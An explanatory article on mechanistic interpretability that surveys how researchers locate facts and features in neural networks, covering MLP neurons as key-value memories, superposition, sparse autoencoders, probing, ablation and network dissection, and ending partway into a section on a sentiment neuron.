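# Finding where a deep network stores information, by layer and by neuron

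## Layers, neurons and what it means for information to be stored

A trained neural network is a very large collection of numbers. Localization researchers try to find which of those numbers hold a given piece of information and which produce a given behaviour. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers trained networks into parts whose function people can describe. Much of it now deals with large language models, which reproduce many facts about the world that no programmer entered in a form anyone could look up.

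When a language model continues "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", the answer must come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards, because the prompt contains only a person and a relation. A large model has billions of weights, and nothing in their layout shows which ones matter for Merkel. The prompt follows a template from tests of fact editing. For example, *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) pairs the deliberately false statement that Jonathan Littell's mother tongue is Greek with the rephrased prompt "Jonathan Littell, speaker of".

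A developer who knew which weights produce an outdated fact could correct it without retraining the whole model. A company that has to delete someone's personal data needs to know that the data are no longer stored in the weights, since a model can still store information it has stopped giving in its answers. Auditors would like to check which facts a model contains without relying only on the questions they happen to ask.

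A familiar way to explain a network's output is to score the parts of its input. In image recognition, researchers cover regions of a picture with grey squares and measure how the prediction changes. Similarly, if they delete "Merkel" or "mother tongue" from a language model's prompt, the model will probably stop answering "German". This shows that both phrases matter, but not where the weights store the information, because every score belongs to a word in the prompt. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this method feature attribution. They distinguish it from data attribution, which scores the training examples that shaped an output, and component attribution, which scores the neurons, layers and other internal parts that produced it. All three use much the same mathematics (perturbations,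 gradients and linear approximations), but only component attribution scores parts of the network itself.

### From single units to a transformer

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps, its layers. Each unit of a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, sums the products, adds a constant and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function f:

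a = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the input, w the neuron's weights, b the constant, and a the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice of f is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. A convolutional unit, typical of image networks, applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number.

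Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector of d numbers from a learned table. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every later component adds its output. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two steps of a layer in this form:

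x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another learned matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split the score for "German" into one contribution per component. The two equations leave out the normalization steps that rescale the vectors, so in practice the split must also account for the rescaling.

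Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head computes a relevance score for each earlier token from that token's residual vector and the current token's. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted average of the vectors at those earlier positions, transforms it and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Two of the head's weight matrices determine which positions it copies from, and another two determine what it copies.

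An MLP block, by contrast, processes each position separately. In the Merkel prompt, the model predicts the next word from the position of "is", at the end of the sentence. Anything an MLP block adds at the position of "Merkel" can affect that prediction only if an attention head in a later layer carries it across. Even a fact stored entirely in one MLP block would need other components to reach the output.

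### The MLP block as a sum over neurons

The neurons in a transformer are the hidden units of its MLP blocks. Each one has two sets of weights, and the output of the whole block is a sum over them:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

The vector kᵢ, often called the key, describes the pattern that neuron i detects: the product kᵢ · x is large when the residual stream points in a similar direction. The vector vᵢ, the value, is what the neuron writes. The activation f(kᵢ · x) sets how much of vᵢ the neuron adds to the residual stream. (Some models also add constants, which the formula omits.)

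Suppose, for example, that a neuron's key matches the residual stream just after the words "Angela Merkel", and that its value raises the score of "German". On the Merkel prompt, kᵢ · x might equal 3, and the neuron would add 3vᵢ. On a prompt about Catherine Deneuve, the product might be −2, so ReLU would set it to zero and the neuron would add nothing. If real models worked this way, we could find where a fact is stored by finding a single neuron.

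In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined a 16-layer model with vectors of 1,024 numbers and 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 neurons in all. They found the training passages that activated individual neurons most strongly. One neuron in layer 13 responded to text that ends in the middle of a time range, such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until". For a neuron in layer 15, the value vector favoured the word "each", and 68% of the 50 passages that activated it most strongly continued with "each".

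Such clean pairs of pattern and prediction were rare. Geva and colleagues compared the word that each neuron's value vector scored highest with the word that followed the passage activating the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers the match rate rose to about 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons. The comparison assumes that a value vector in any layer can be translated directly into words, which may not hold in the lower layers. Each layer's output also combined many neurons. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's highest-scoring word was not the highest-scoring word of any single neuron in it.

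MLP blocks are an obvious place to look for facts because they contain roughly two-thirds of each layer's weights. Each neuron has 2d weights, d in the key and d in the value. A block typically has 4d neurons (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025), so it has 8d² weights. The attention heads in the same layer have about 4d².

Many current models use neurons with a second reading vector, gᵢ, whose dot product with the residual stream acts as a gate on the first. In the common SwiGLU version, neuron i contributes Swish(gᵢ · x)(kᵢ · x)vᵢ, where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Llama and OLMo use this version and Gemma uses a close variant, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes gated blocks as standard in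 modern transformers. The output is still a sum over neurons, but each neuron's activation now depends on two vectors and can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of vᵢ from the stream. Researchers who label a neuron using only its highest activations can miss what it does when its activation is negative.

### Present during a run, kept between runs

The phrase "where the information is" can refer to a model's activations or to its weights. The model computes activations afresh for each input, and they exist only while it processes that input. Weights persist from one run to the next. When the model processes a soup recipe, its activations may contain nothing about Merkel, but it still has the weights that later produce "German" when it is asked about her.

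Information can also be present in a layer's activations without being stored in that layer. If the prompt is "Angela Merkel, who grew up speaking German, was born in", information about her language will appear in the activations of many layers because the prompt contained it. Finding "German" in layer 20 shows that the information was there during that run, but not whether layer 20 stored it or received it from an earlier layer or from the prompt.

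The model may also store nothing that corresponds to the fact as a person would state it. It could associate Merkel with Germany and Germany with German, and combine the two when the prompt calls for it. It could also rely on the name looking German, in which case it would give the same answer for an invented person with a similar name. All three possibilities produce the same completion on this prompt, so a researcher has to use other prompts to tell them apart, such as ones about people whose names suggest the wrong language.

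If a neuron's activation is zero on every input, the neuron adds nothing, exactly as if its value vector were zero. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) relies on this equivalence to draw conclusions about parameters from switching off activations. The equivalence does not extend to other interventions. For instance, copying an activation from one run into another changes a single computation and does not correspond to any fixed change in the weights.

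### Three senses of "localized"

The claim that a fact has been localized often means different things in different studies. A survey posted as a preprint in August 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes three senses and argues that much of the disagreement in the field comes from confusing them. The distinction is useful because each sense calls for a different experiment.

Representational localization means that the information can be read out of a small set of units. To test for it, a researcher could record the activations of 20 neurons while the model processes the names of several hundred people, then train a probe (a small classifier) to predict each person's mother tongue from those 20 numbers. The researcher would then apply the probe to Merkel and other people who were not in its training data. If it predicts their mother tongues correctly, such as German for Merkel,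 the neurons carried that information, though the model may not have used it.

Causal localization means that intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour that depends on the information. To test for it, the researcher would set the same 20 neurons to zero while the model runs on the Merkel prompt, and measure how far the probability of "German" falls. This test can give the opposite result from the first, since neurons whose activations clearly indicate a person's language may have little effect on the next word.

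Editable localization means that updating only a small region of the weights can change the information without side effects. A researcher could adjust one matrix in one MLP block until the model gives "French" as Merkel's mother tongue. The edit should carry over to rephrased prompts, such as "Angela Merkel spoke the language", and leave the model's answer about Deneuve's mother tongue unchanged. Even an edit that did both would not prove that the matrix stored the original fact, because a change in one place can override information from another.

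*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) concludes that models spread the computation of a fact very widely, and suggests that this may explain why causal and editing experiments tend to point to different places.

A claim in any of the three senses also has to name its unit, and "layer 17", "attention head 5 in layer 17" and "neuron 2,310 in layer 17" differ greatly in precision. The unit may also be a direction, which is a specific weighted combination of many neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction (superposition), so information that looks scattered across neurons may lie along a single direction.

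The claim also needs a size limit, since every fact is "localized" in the model as a whole. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, 20 neurons are about 0.03% of the total, while a single MLP block contains 4,096 neurons and more than eight million weights. Finally, the result needs a comparison set. If switching off 20 selected neurons halves the probability of "German", the result is informative only if switching off 20 random neurons from the same layers has a much smaller effect. Probes and edits need the same comparison, because they sometimes work well at sites that nobody had a reason to choose.

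### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Causal claims about a set of units vary in strength, and three terms distinguish them. The set is necessary for a behaviour if removing the units destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if supplying the units' activations restores the behaviour after something else has broken it. It is specific if the intervention does not affect other behaviours.

Necessity, sufficiency and specificity do not imply one another. Zeroing the whole table of token vectors would stop the model from answering "German", but it would stop everything else too, so the table is necessary without being specific. If two redundant groups of neurons can each produce "German", each is sufficient but neither is necessary, and a researcher who removes one group at a time may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

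Elhelo and colleagues tested all three properties together on facts such as (France, capital-of, Paris). They posed each fact in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each combination of fact and format, an optimization procedure searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that met the three criteria:

- For necessity, they set the selected components to zero and checked whether the model lost the answer.
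- For sufficiency, they replaced "France" in the prompt with meaningless placeholder tokens, copied in the selected components' activations from a run on the intact prompt, and checked whether "Paris" came back.
- For specificity, they checked that neither intervention had much effect on other facts in the same format, or on the same fact in other formats.

The procedure found such sets in all four models examined. For the official languages of countries, in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, removing a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, while accuracy elsewhere changed by at most 8%. Copying the activations into the damaged prompt recovered between 69% and 102% of the lost accuracy. The evaluation used phrasings that were not used in the search. Still, the search was designed to find sets with these properties, so its success shows that such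 sets exist, but not whether others would do as well. Where accuracy fell by only 29%, the model kept most of its accuracy without the selected components.

More unexpectedly, the same fact had different sets of components for different formats. To keep the sets separate, the researchers barred each search from reusing components selected by earlier ones, but the sets hardly overlapped even without that rule. The question of where the model stores the Merkel fact may therefore be incomplete unless it specifies how the model is to express the fact.

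Evidence from training also suggests that different question formats do not all draw on a single store of facts. Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B. If there were a single store, a fact that the model could already give in one format should also appear in any other format that the model had generally learned to handle. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, it did not appear on time. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%, though it dropped to 33.5% under the strictest threshold for counting a fact as known. These results could still be compatible with a single store if a model has to learn the route from each format to each fact separately. In either case, a change that corrects or deletes a fact for one kind of question may fail for another.

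Deleting components is also less effective when a model can reason before it answers. After Elhelo and colleagues removed the components for one format, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy when it was allowed to write out its reasoning before answering. A model that can no longer complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" might still reach "German" if it can reason first.

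## What theory says about where information can sit

### One cell per concept, or a pattern across many

Neuroscientists argued about where the brain stores information long before anyone trained a language model. At one extreme is the idea that the brain has a separate cell for each concept, nicknamed the "grandmother cell" after a hypothetical neuron that responds only to a person's grandmother.

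If language models represented each concept with its own neuron, a search by neuron would be easy. One neuron would be active whenever the text concerned Angela Merkel, however the text referred to her, and inactive otherwise. Deleting that neuron would remove the model's information about Merkel and leave its information about everyone else intact. But a network with 65,536 neurons could represent at most 65,536 concepts.

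*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes an alternative to giving each concept its own unit, in which each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Twenty on-off units can represent only 20 concepts if each concept has its own unit, but they can form 2²⁰, or about a million, different patterns. Similar concepts can also have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to the other. In their example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions becomes more inclined to conclude that gorillas do too.

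If this picture is right, a search by neuron should fail, because many neurons would be weakly related to Merkel and none would be dedicated to her. Removing any one of them would slightly damage many unrelated concepts.

Smolensky (1986), in *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, pointed out that whether information is local or distributed depends partly on the choice of coordinates. A researcher can describe the state of a network with one axis per unit or one axis per concept. In a linear network the two descriptions are equivalent, so a concept that involves every unit is still local along its own axis. Real networks have nonlinear functions between their layers, which make some coordinates more natural than others.

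### Three features in two neurons

A network can also represent more features than it has axes, where a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is about Merkel". This is called superposition, and it is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that they have no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. They provisionally define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledge that this is slightly circular.

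Suppose a network has two neurons and three features to represent: Merkel, soup recipes and football results. It can give them three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

- Merkel: (1, 0)
- soup: (−1/2, 0.87)
- football: (−1/2, −0.87)

When a feature is active, the network adds its direction to the two neurons' activations. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

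| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readouts (Merkel, soup, football) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| soup | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Merkel and soup | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the two false readings are negative and the ReLU removes them, so the output is exact. When two are active, the output shows the right pair, but each at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the network cannot distinguish the input from one with no active features.

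The first neuron's activation rises for Merkel and falls for soup and football, while the second's rises for soup, falls for football and does not change for Merkel. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature, even though each feature has its own precise direction.

Ablating a neuron in this network would give confusing results. If a researcher sets the second neuron to zero while the text is about soup, the activations become (−0.5, 0), and the readouts after the ReLU are 0 for Merkel and 0.25 each for soup and football. The readouts no longer distinguish soup from football, so the researcher might conclude that the second neuron stores soup. But the first neuron still carries part of the soup signal, and the second is just as important for football.

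### Why sparse features make sharing worthwhile

The arrangement pays off only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose that each of the three is simply on or off, independently of the others, with probability p, and that all three matter equally. The network could give Merkel and soup a neuron each and always make the same best guess about football. Its expected squared error would then be p(1 − p). With the three directions above, it makes no error when zero or one feature is active, an error of 0.5 when two are active, and an error of 3 when all three are. The expected error is:

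0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

Sharing gives a smaller error than leaving football out whenever each feature is active on less than a third of inputs. The error from sharing is about 65 times smaller if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, but more than twice as large if each is active on half of them.

Most properties of text are sparse in this sense; for example, very few passages mention any particular person. To test whether training finds such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues built networks that compress a list of synthetic features into a smaller number of dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the network had five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions.

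When the five features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A network without the final ReLU never did this, and the loss function explains the difference. When a single feature i is active at full strength, the ReLU network's loss is a sum of terms of this form:

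Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, Iᵢ its importance and bᵢ an adjustable constant. The left-hand term falls as the network represents the feature more fully. The sum on the right measures interference, the false signal that the active feature produces in the others. In the three-feature example each product wⱼ · wᵢ is −0.5, so the ReLU sets the interference to zero. In a linear network, each such product would add 0.25 to the loss. A slightly negative bⱼ can remove small positive interference, such as that between neighbouring corners of a pentagon.

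A large network has far more room for features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, even though at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other. In 1,024 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude, so one active feature barely disturbs the readout of another.

The features in these experiments were mostly independent, unlike those in real text, where Merkel, Germany and the German language tend to appear together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, criticize the field for relying on this idealized case. Elhage and colleagues also ran some small experiments with features that always occurred together. Their networks tended to give these features perpendicular directions. When there was too little room for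 that, the networks placed the features side by side, and with even less room, they merged a pair into a single direction representing the sum. A real model might similarly merge Merkel with other things that usually accompany her, leaving no direction for Merkel alone.

### When a neuron is a meaningful unit

In the three-feature network, the choice of which neuron responds to Merkel is arbitrary. Rotating all three directions by 90 degrees moves Merkel to (0, 1), so the second neuron carries the whole Merkel signal and the first carries none. The rotation doesn't change the dot products between the directions or any of the network's outputs. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes its axes special.

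"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the transformer's residual stream as having no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture does not favor any particular set of directions. Rotating the stream and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that read from it would leave the model's function unchanged. Asking what the 300th number of the residual stream represents is therefore not much more sensible than asking about any other direction.

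The hidden layer of an MLP block has a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation before that step would change the result. This encourages features to align with individual neurons during training, but does not guarantee it.

Elhage and colleagues studied how these pressures balance by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were active 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons and another three shared the remaining two. At 5% to 8%, the five neurons represented eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. Below about 4%, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. One network can therefore contain both single-feature and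 polysemantic neurons, with the more important features getting their own neurons.

These were the best of 1,000 trained networks for each setting. The task only required the network to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU was a hindrance. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to compute absolute values, a task where the ReLU is useful, and found that networks can also compute on features in superposition. They say it is unclear how far these results apply to real models.

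### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other causes. The simplest is a network with no more features than neurons, whose features are perpendicular to one another but rotated away from the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to several features, but the features do not interfere with one another. The other two causes are features that the network represents nonlinearly, and representations built up compositionally without separate features.

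In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata makes a more sweeping objection. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, which come from InceptionV1, an early image network. One of them responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped popularize the earlier interpretation, now describes it as a detector of V shapes. He blames architectural problems for much of the confusion in the last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He reports that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret in a network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data.

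For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches out from its original one. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* reproduces the essay's example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The two theories predict different mixtures. Under superposition, a Merkel neuron might also respond to soup recipes, because Merkel and soup recipes rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, it would be more likely to respond to other chancellors or to words derived from her name.

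Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. thezvi notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, since both the models and the standards differ.

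Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. A neuron with a "main job" and offshoots may still have other responses that could affect the output. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, several neurons could share one meaning, so single-meaning neurons would make a fact easier to find but would not show that it is stored in one place.

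### Rewriting activations in a larger dictionary

If features are directions and outnumber the neurons, researchers need some way to find the directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most widely used attempt. An SAE takes the activations a of one layer and passes them through a much wider hidden layer of its own:

z = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

The entries of z are feature activations, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to minimize ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total size of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ to set how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. In one small transformer, an SAE represented the activations of a 512-neuron layer with more than 4,000 features.

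An SAE describes what is present in a layer but not how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features tend to combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To trace how an MLP block turns one SAE feature into another, a researcher has to account for all of these neurons, and the result holds only for the input being studied.

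Their alternative, the transcoder, has the same form as an SAE but receives the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output. It is in effect a wider, sparser substitute for the block. Each feature has a reading vector and a writing vector, much like the keys and values of ordinary neurons. When a feature in one layer is active, its direct contribution to a feature in a later layer, at the same token position, is:

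(activation of the earlier feature) × (its writing vector · the later feature's reading vector)

Only the activation depends on the prompt, so researchers can compute the dot product from the weights and examine the connection without running the model. For one feature in the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, for example, Dunefsky and colleagues found the strongest direct connections to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", endings of European surnames, mainly Polish. A similar feature for German surnames could help a model predict Merkel's native language.

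To compare the two methods, the researchers looked at 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. They judged each feature by the passages that activated it most strongly, so the test gives little evidence about its weaker activations.

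Both methods look for features in a dictionary instead of individual neurons, so the answer depends on the dictionary. An SAE that uses too few features per input tends to merge correlated features, and one that uses too many can settle on degenerate solutions. One setting might produce a feature for Merkel, while another produces a feature that blends Merkel with German politics. The training objective doesn't determine which setting is correct.

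Good scores for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are also limited evidence that it has found what the model learned. On some tests of interpretability, probing and causal editing, SAEs that researchers deliberately kept partly random have done about as well as fully trained ones. Tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss many of those features. SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights often get similar scores on the usual summary measures to those fitted to trained transformers. One possible reason is that text itself contains many sparse, overlapping features, which a random network largely preserves. If so, an SAE may recover structure in the input rather than anything the model learned.

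A larger dictionary may not be necessary, since recent work finds that neurons can describe a circuit about as sparsely as SAE features do. Other researchers avoid the problem by training models in which most weights are zero. Finding a feature in an SAE does not show which of the original weights store the information. Anyone who wants to delete the Merkel fact still has to work out which of the model's parameters produce that feature's direction, and which other features the deletion would damage.

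### What a later layer can add

Changing coordinates can make information easier to find without creating any. Information theory states the general rule as the data-processing inequality. Let Y be some property of interest, such as a person's mother tongue, and let H₅ and H₆ be the complete states of a model after layers 5 and 6. Since the model computes H₆ from H₅ alone, using fixed weights:

I(Y; H₆) ≤ I(Y; H₅)

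The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Layer 6 can preserve the information layer 5 contained about the person or lose some of it, but cannot add any.

Suppose a linear probe predicts mother tongue with 60% accuracy from layer 5 and 95% from layer 15. If the probe reads the whole state, the information must already have been in layer 5 in a form the probe could not use, rather than being added by a later layer. For example, let two neurons a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the property be whether they differ. No weighted sum of a and b with a cutoff separates the two cases. If the next layer computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), the result is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, so a linear probe succeeds perfectly there even though the amount of information has not increased.

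The Merkel prompt obeys the rule even though it never mentions German, because the name identifies a person with a particular mother tongue. Across a population of uniquely named people, the name determines the language, just as it determines a telephone number for anyone who has the directory. Mutual information measures what the name determines, regardless of how hard it is to look up. The weights act as the directory, and the inequality does not show at which layer the lookup happens.

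A single token position can gain information from other positions. At the start, the vector at "is" is the same for Merkel and Deneuve, apart from any information about word order, so it contains nothing about which person the prompt names. An attention head can then copy that information from the position of the name. The inequality applies to the state at all positions taken together, so a rise in accuracy at "is" may only show when the information arrived from another position.

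The probe can also learn the languages from its training labels instead of reading them from the model. Given 300 names, each with a distinct vector of 1,024 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any assignment of languages to names, including a random one. High accuracy on those names would show only that their vectors differ. Testing on people the probe has not seen rules out simple memorization, but the probe could still learn that certain surname endings go with German, and it would then answer correctly for Merkel even if the model had no fact about her.

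### Bits per parameter

The amount a model can store is also limited. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates, universities and employers. Because the facts were randomly generated, they could calculate how many bits a model needed to reproduce them. Across a range of model sizes, the models stored about two bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, and about one bit after 100 times.

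Choosing among 64 equally likely languages takes six bits, which is the capacity of three weights at two bits per parameter. The two-bit figure is an average, the total amount of recovered knowledge divided by the number of parameters, so it does not mean that three particular weights hold the answer.

A memory can be used to full capacity even when no item in it has its own address. For example, two memory cells can store the numbers a and b by holding a + b in one cell and a − b in the other. The pair stores exactly two numbers, and half the sum of the cells gives a. Neither cell contains a by itself, and changing a without changing b requires updating both.

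A weight matrix can store facts in a similar way. Represent each subject by a vector sₖ of length 1 and its answer by a vector tₖ, and add up one product per fact:

W = Σₖ tₖ sₖᵀ

This is a linear associative memory. Multiplying it by the vector for Merkel, s₁, gives:

W s₁ = t₁ + Σₖ≠₁ (sₖ · s₁) tₖ

The first term is Merkel's answer, and the rest is interference from the facts about other people. If the subject vectors are nearly perpendicular, the interference is small and the correct answer usually still scores highest. Each fact contributes to almost every entry of the matrix. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the Merkel fact would be spread over more than a million weights, each of which would also help store other facts. Subtracting t₁s₁ᵀ would still remove the Merkel fact and leave the others largely intact, so a fact can be easy to isolate as a pattern of weights even though no small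 group of weights contains it.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that the capacity of associative memories, whether linear matrices or MLPs, grows in proportion to the number of parameters. This is consistent with the constant rate that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The post *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a related idea on a small scale, in which a handcrafted network uses computation in superposition to recognize valid pairs of first and last names.

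Nichani and colleagues also analyse a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP. They prove that it can answer every question in a synthetic set of facts if it has enough weights in either the attention layer or the MLP. The number of weights needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that, with enough training, transformers without MLP blocks stored close to two bits per parameter. Two models could therefore give the same answer to every question, such as "German" for Merkel, while one stores the facts in its MLP blocks and the other in its attention heads.

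## Looking for neurons that respond to one thing

A simple way to find out what a neuron represents is to run many inputs through the network, record the neuron's activation on each one, and look for what the inputs with the highest activations have in common. If the 25 passages with the highest activations all mention Angela Merkel, a researcher might label the neuron a Merkel neuron. The researcher can also start from the concept, by collecting passages that mention Merkel and passages that don't, then looking for the neuron whose activation best separates the two groups.

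Recording doesn't change the network, so recording alone can show that a neuron carries some information, but not that the network uses it. The method also works for units other than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for anything that yields one number per input, including a direction in activation space or a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

### Matching units to labelled pictures

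Early studies of image networks relied on people to look at a unit's strongest images and name what they saw. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The procedure for each convolutional unit has four steps:

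1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's map of activations for each.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area with the labelled area for every concept.

The score for the comparison is the intersection over union, added up over all images:

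IoU = (area that is both marked and labelled) / (area that is marked, labelled or both)

If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 100 pixels, and 40 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 40/160, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. Two areas of equal size reach that IoU when they share only about 8% of each area's pixels, so a "lamp detector" can miss most of the lamp area. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

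In AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers, units in the first two layers mostly detected colours and textures, and more units in the fifth detected objects and their parts. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels that people had written. The automatic labels did worse partly because the list of concepts had few names for the simple patterns that early layers respond to. A unit that responds to something missing from the list gets a low score or a misleading label. For one unit, people wrote "windows" and the procedure chose "chequered".

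Bau and colleagues also tested whether arbitrary directions in a layer would match concepts as well as individual units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, which leaves accuracy unchanged if the next layer reverses it. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Training had aligned many concepts with individual units, at least in this network.

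The team later applied the method to a larger network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and reported the results in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). The 512 units of the network's last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 object classes and 25 parts. One unit in the last layer responded to airplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". A threshold on this one unit distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

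Object detectors do not always appear near the end of a network. In a network with 15 convolutional layers that generates pictures of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found that units in the fifth layer matched the most objects and parts. Some concepts matched several units, and the generator sometimes drew windows while its best "window" unit was inactive. A researcher who finds one good detector therefore can't assume it is the only one.

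### One unit for sentiment

The best-known single unit in a language model comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a recurrent network, a type of language model that preceded transformers, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read each review one byte at a time and predicted the next byte, without any labels showing which reviews were favourable.

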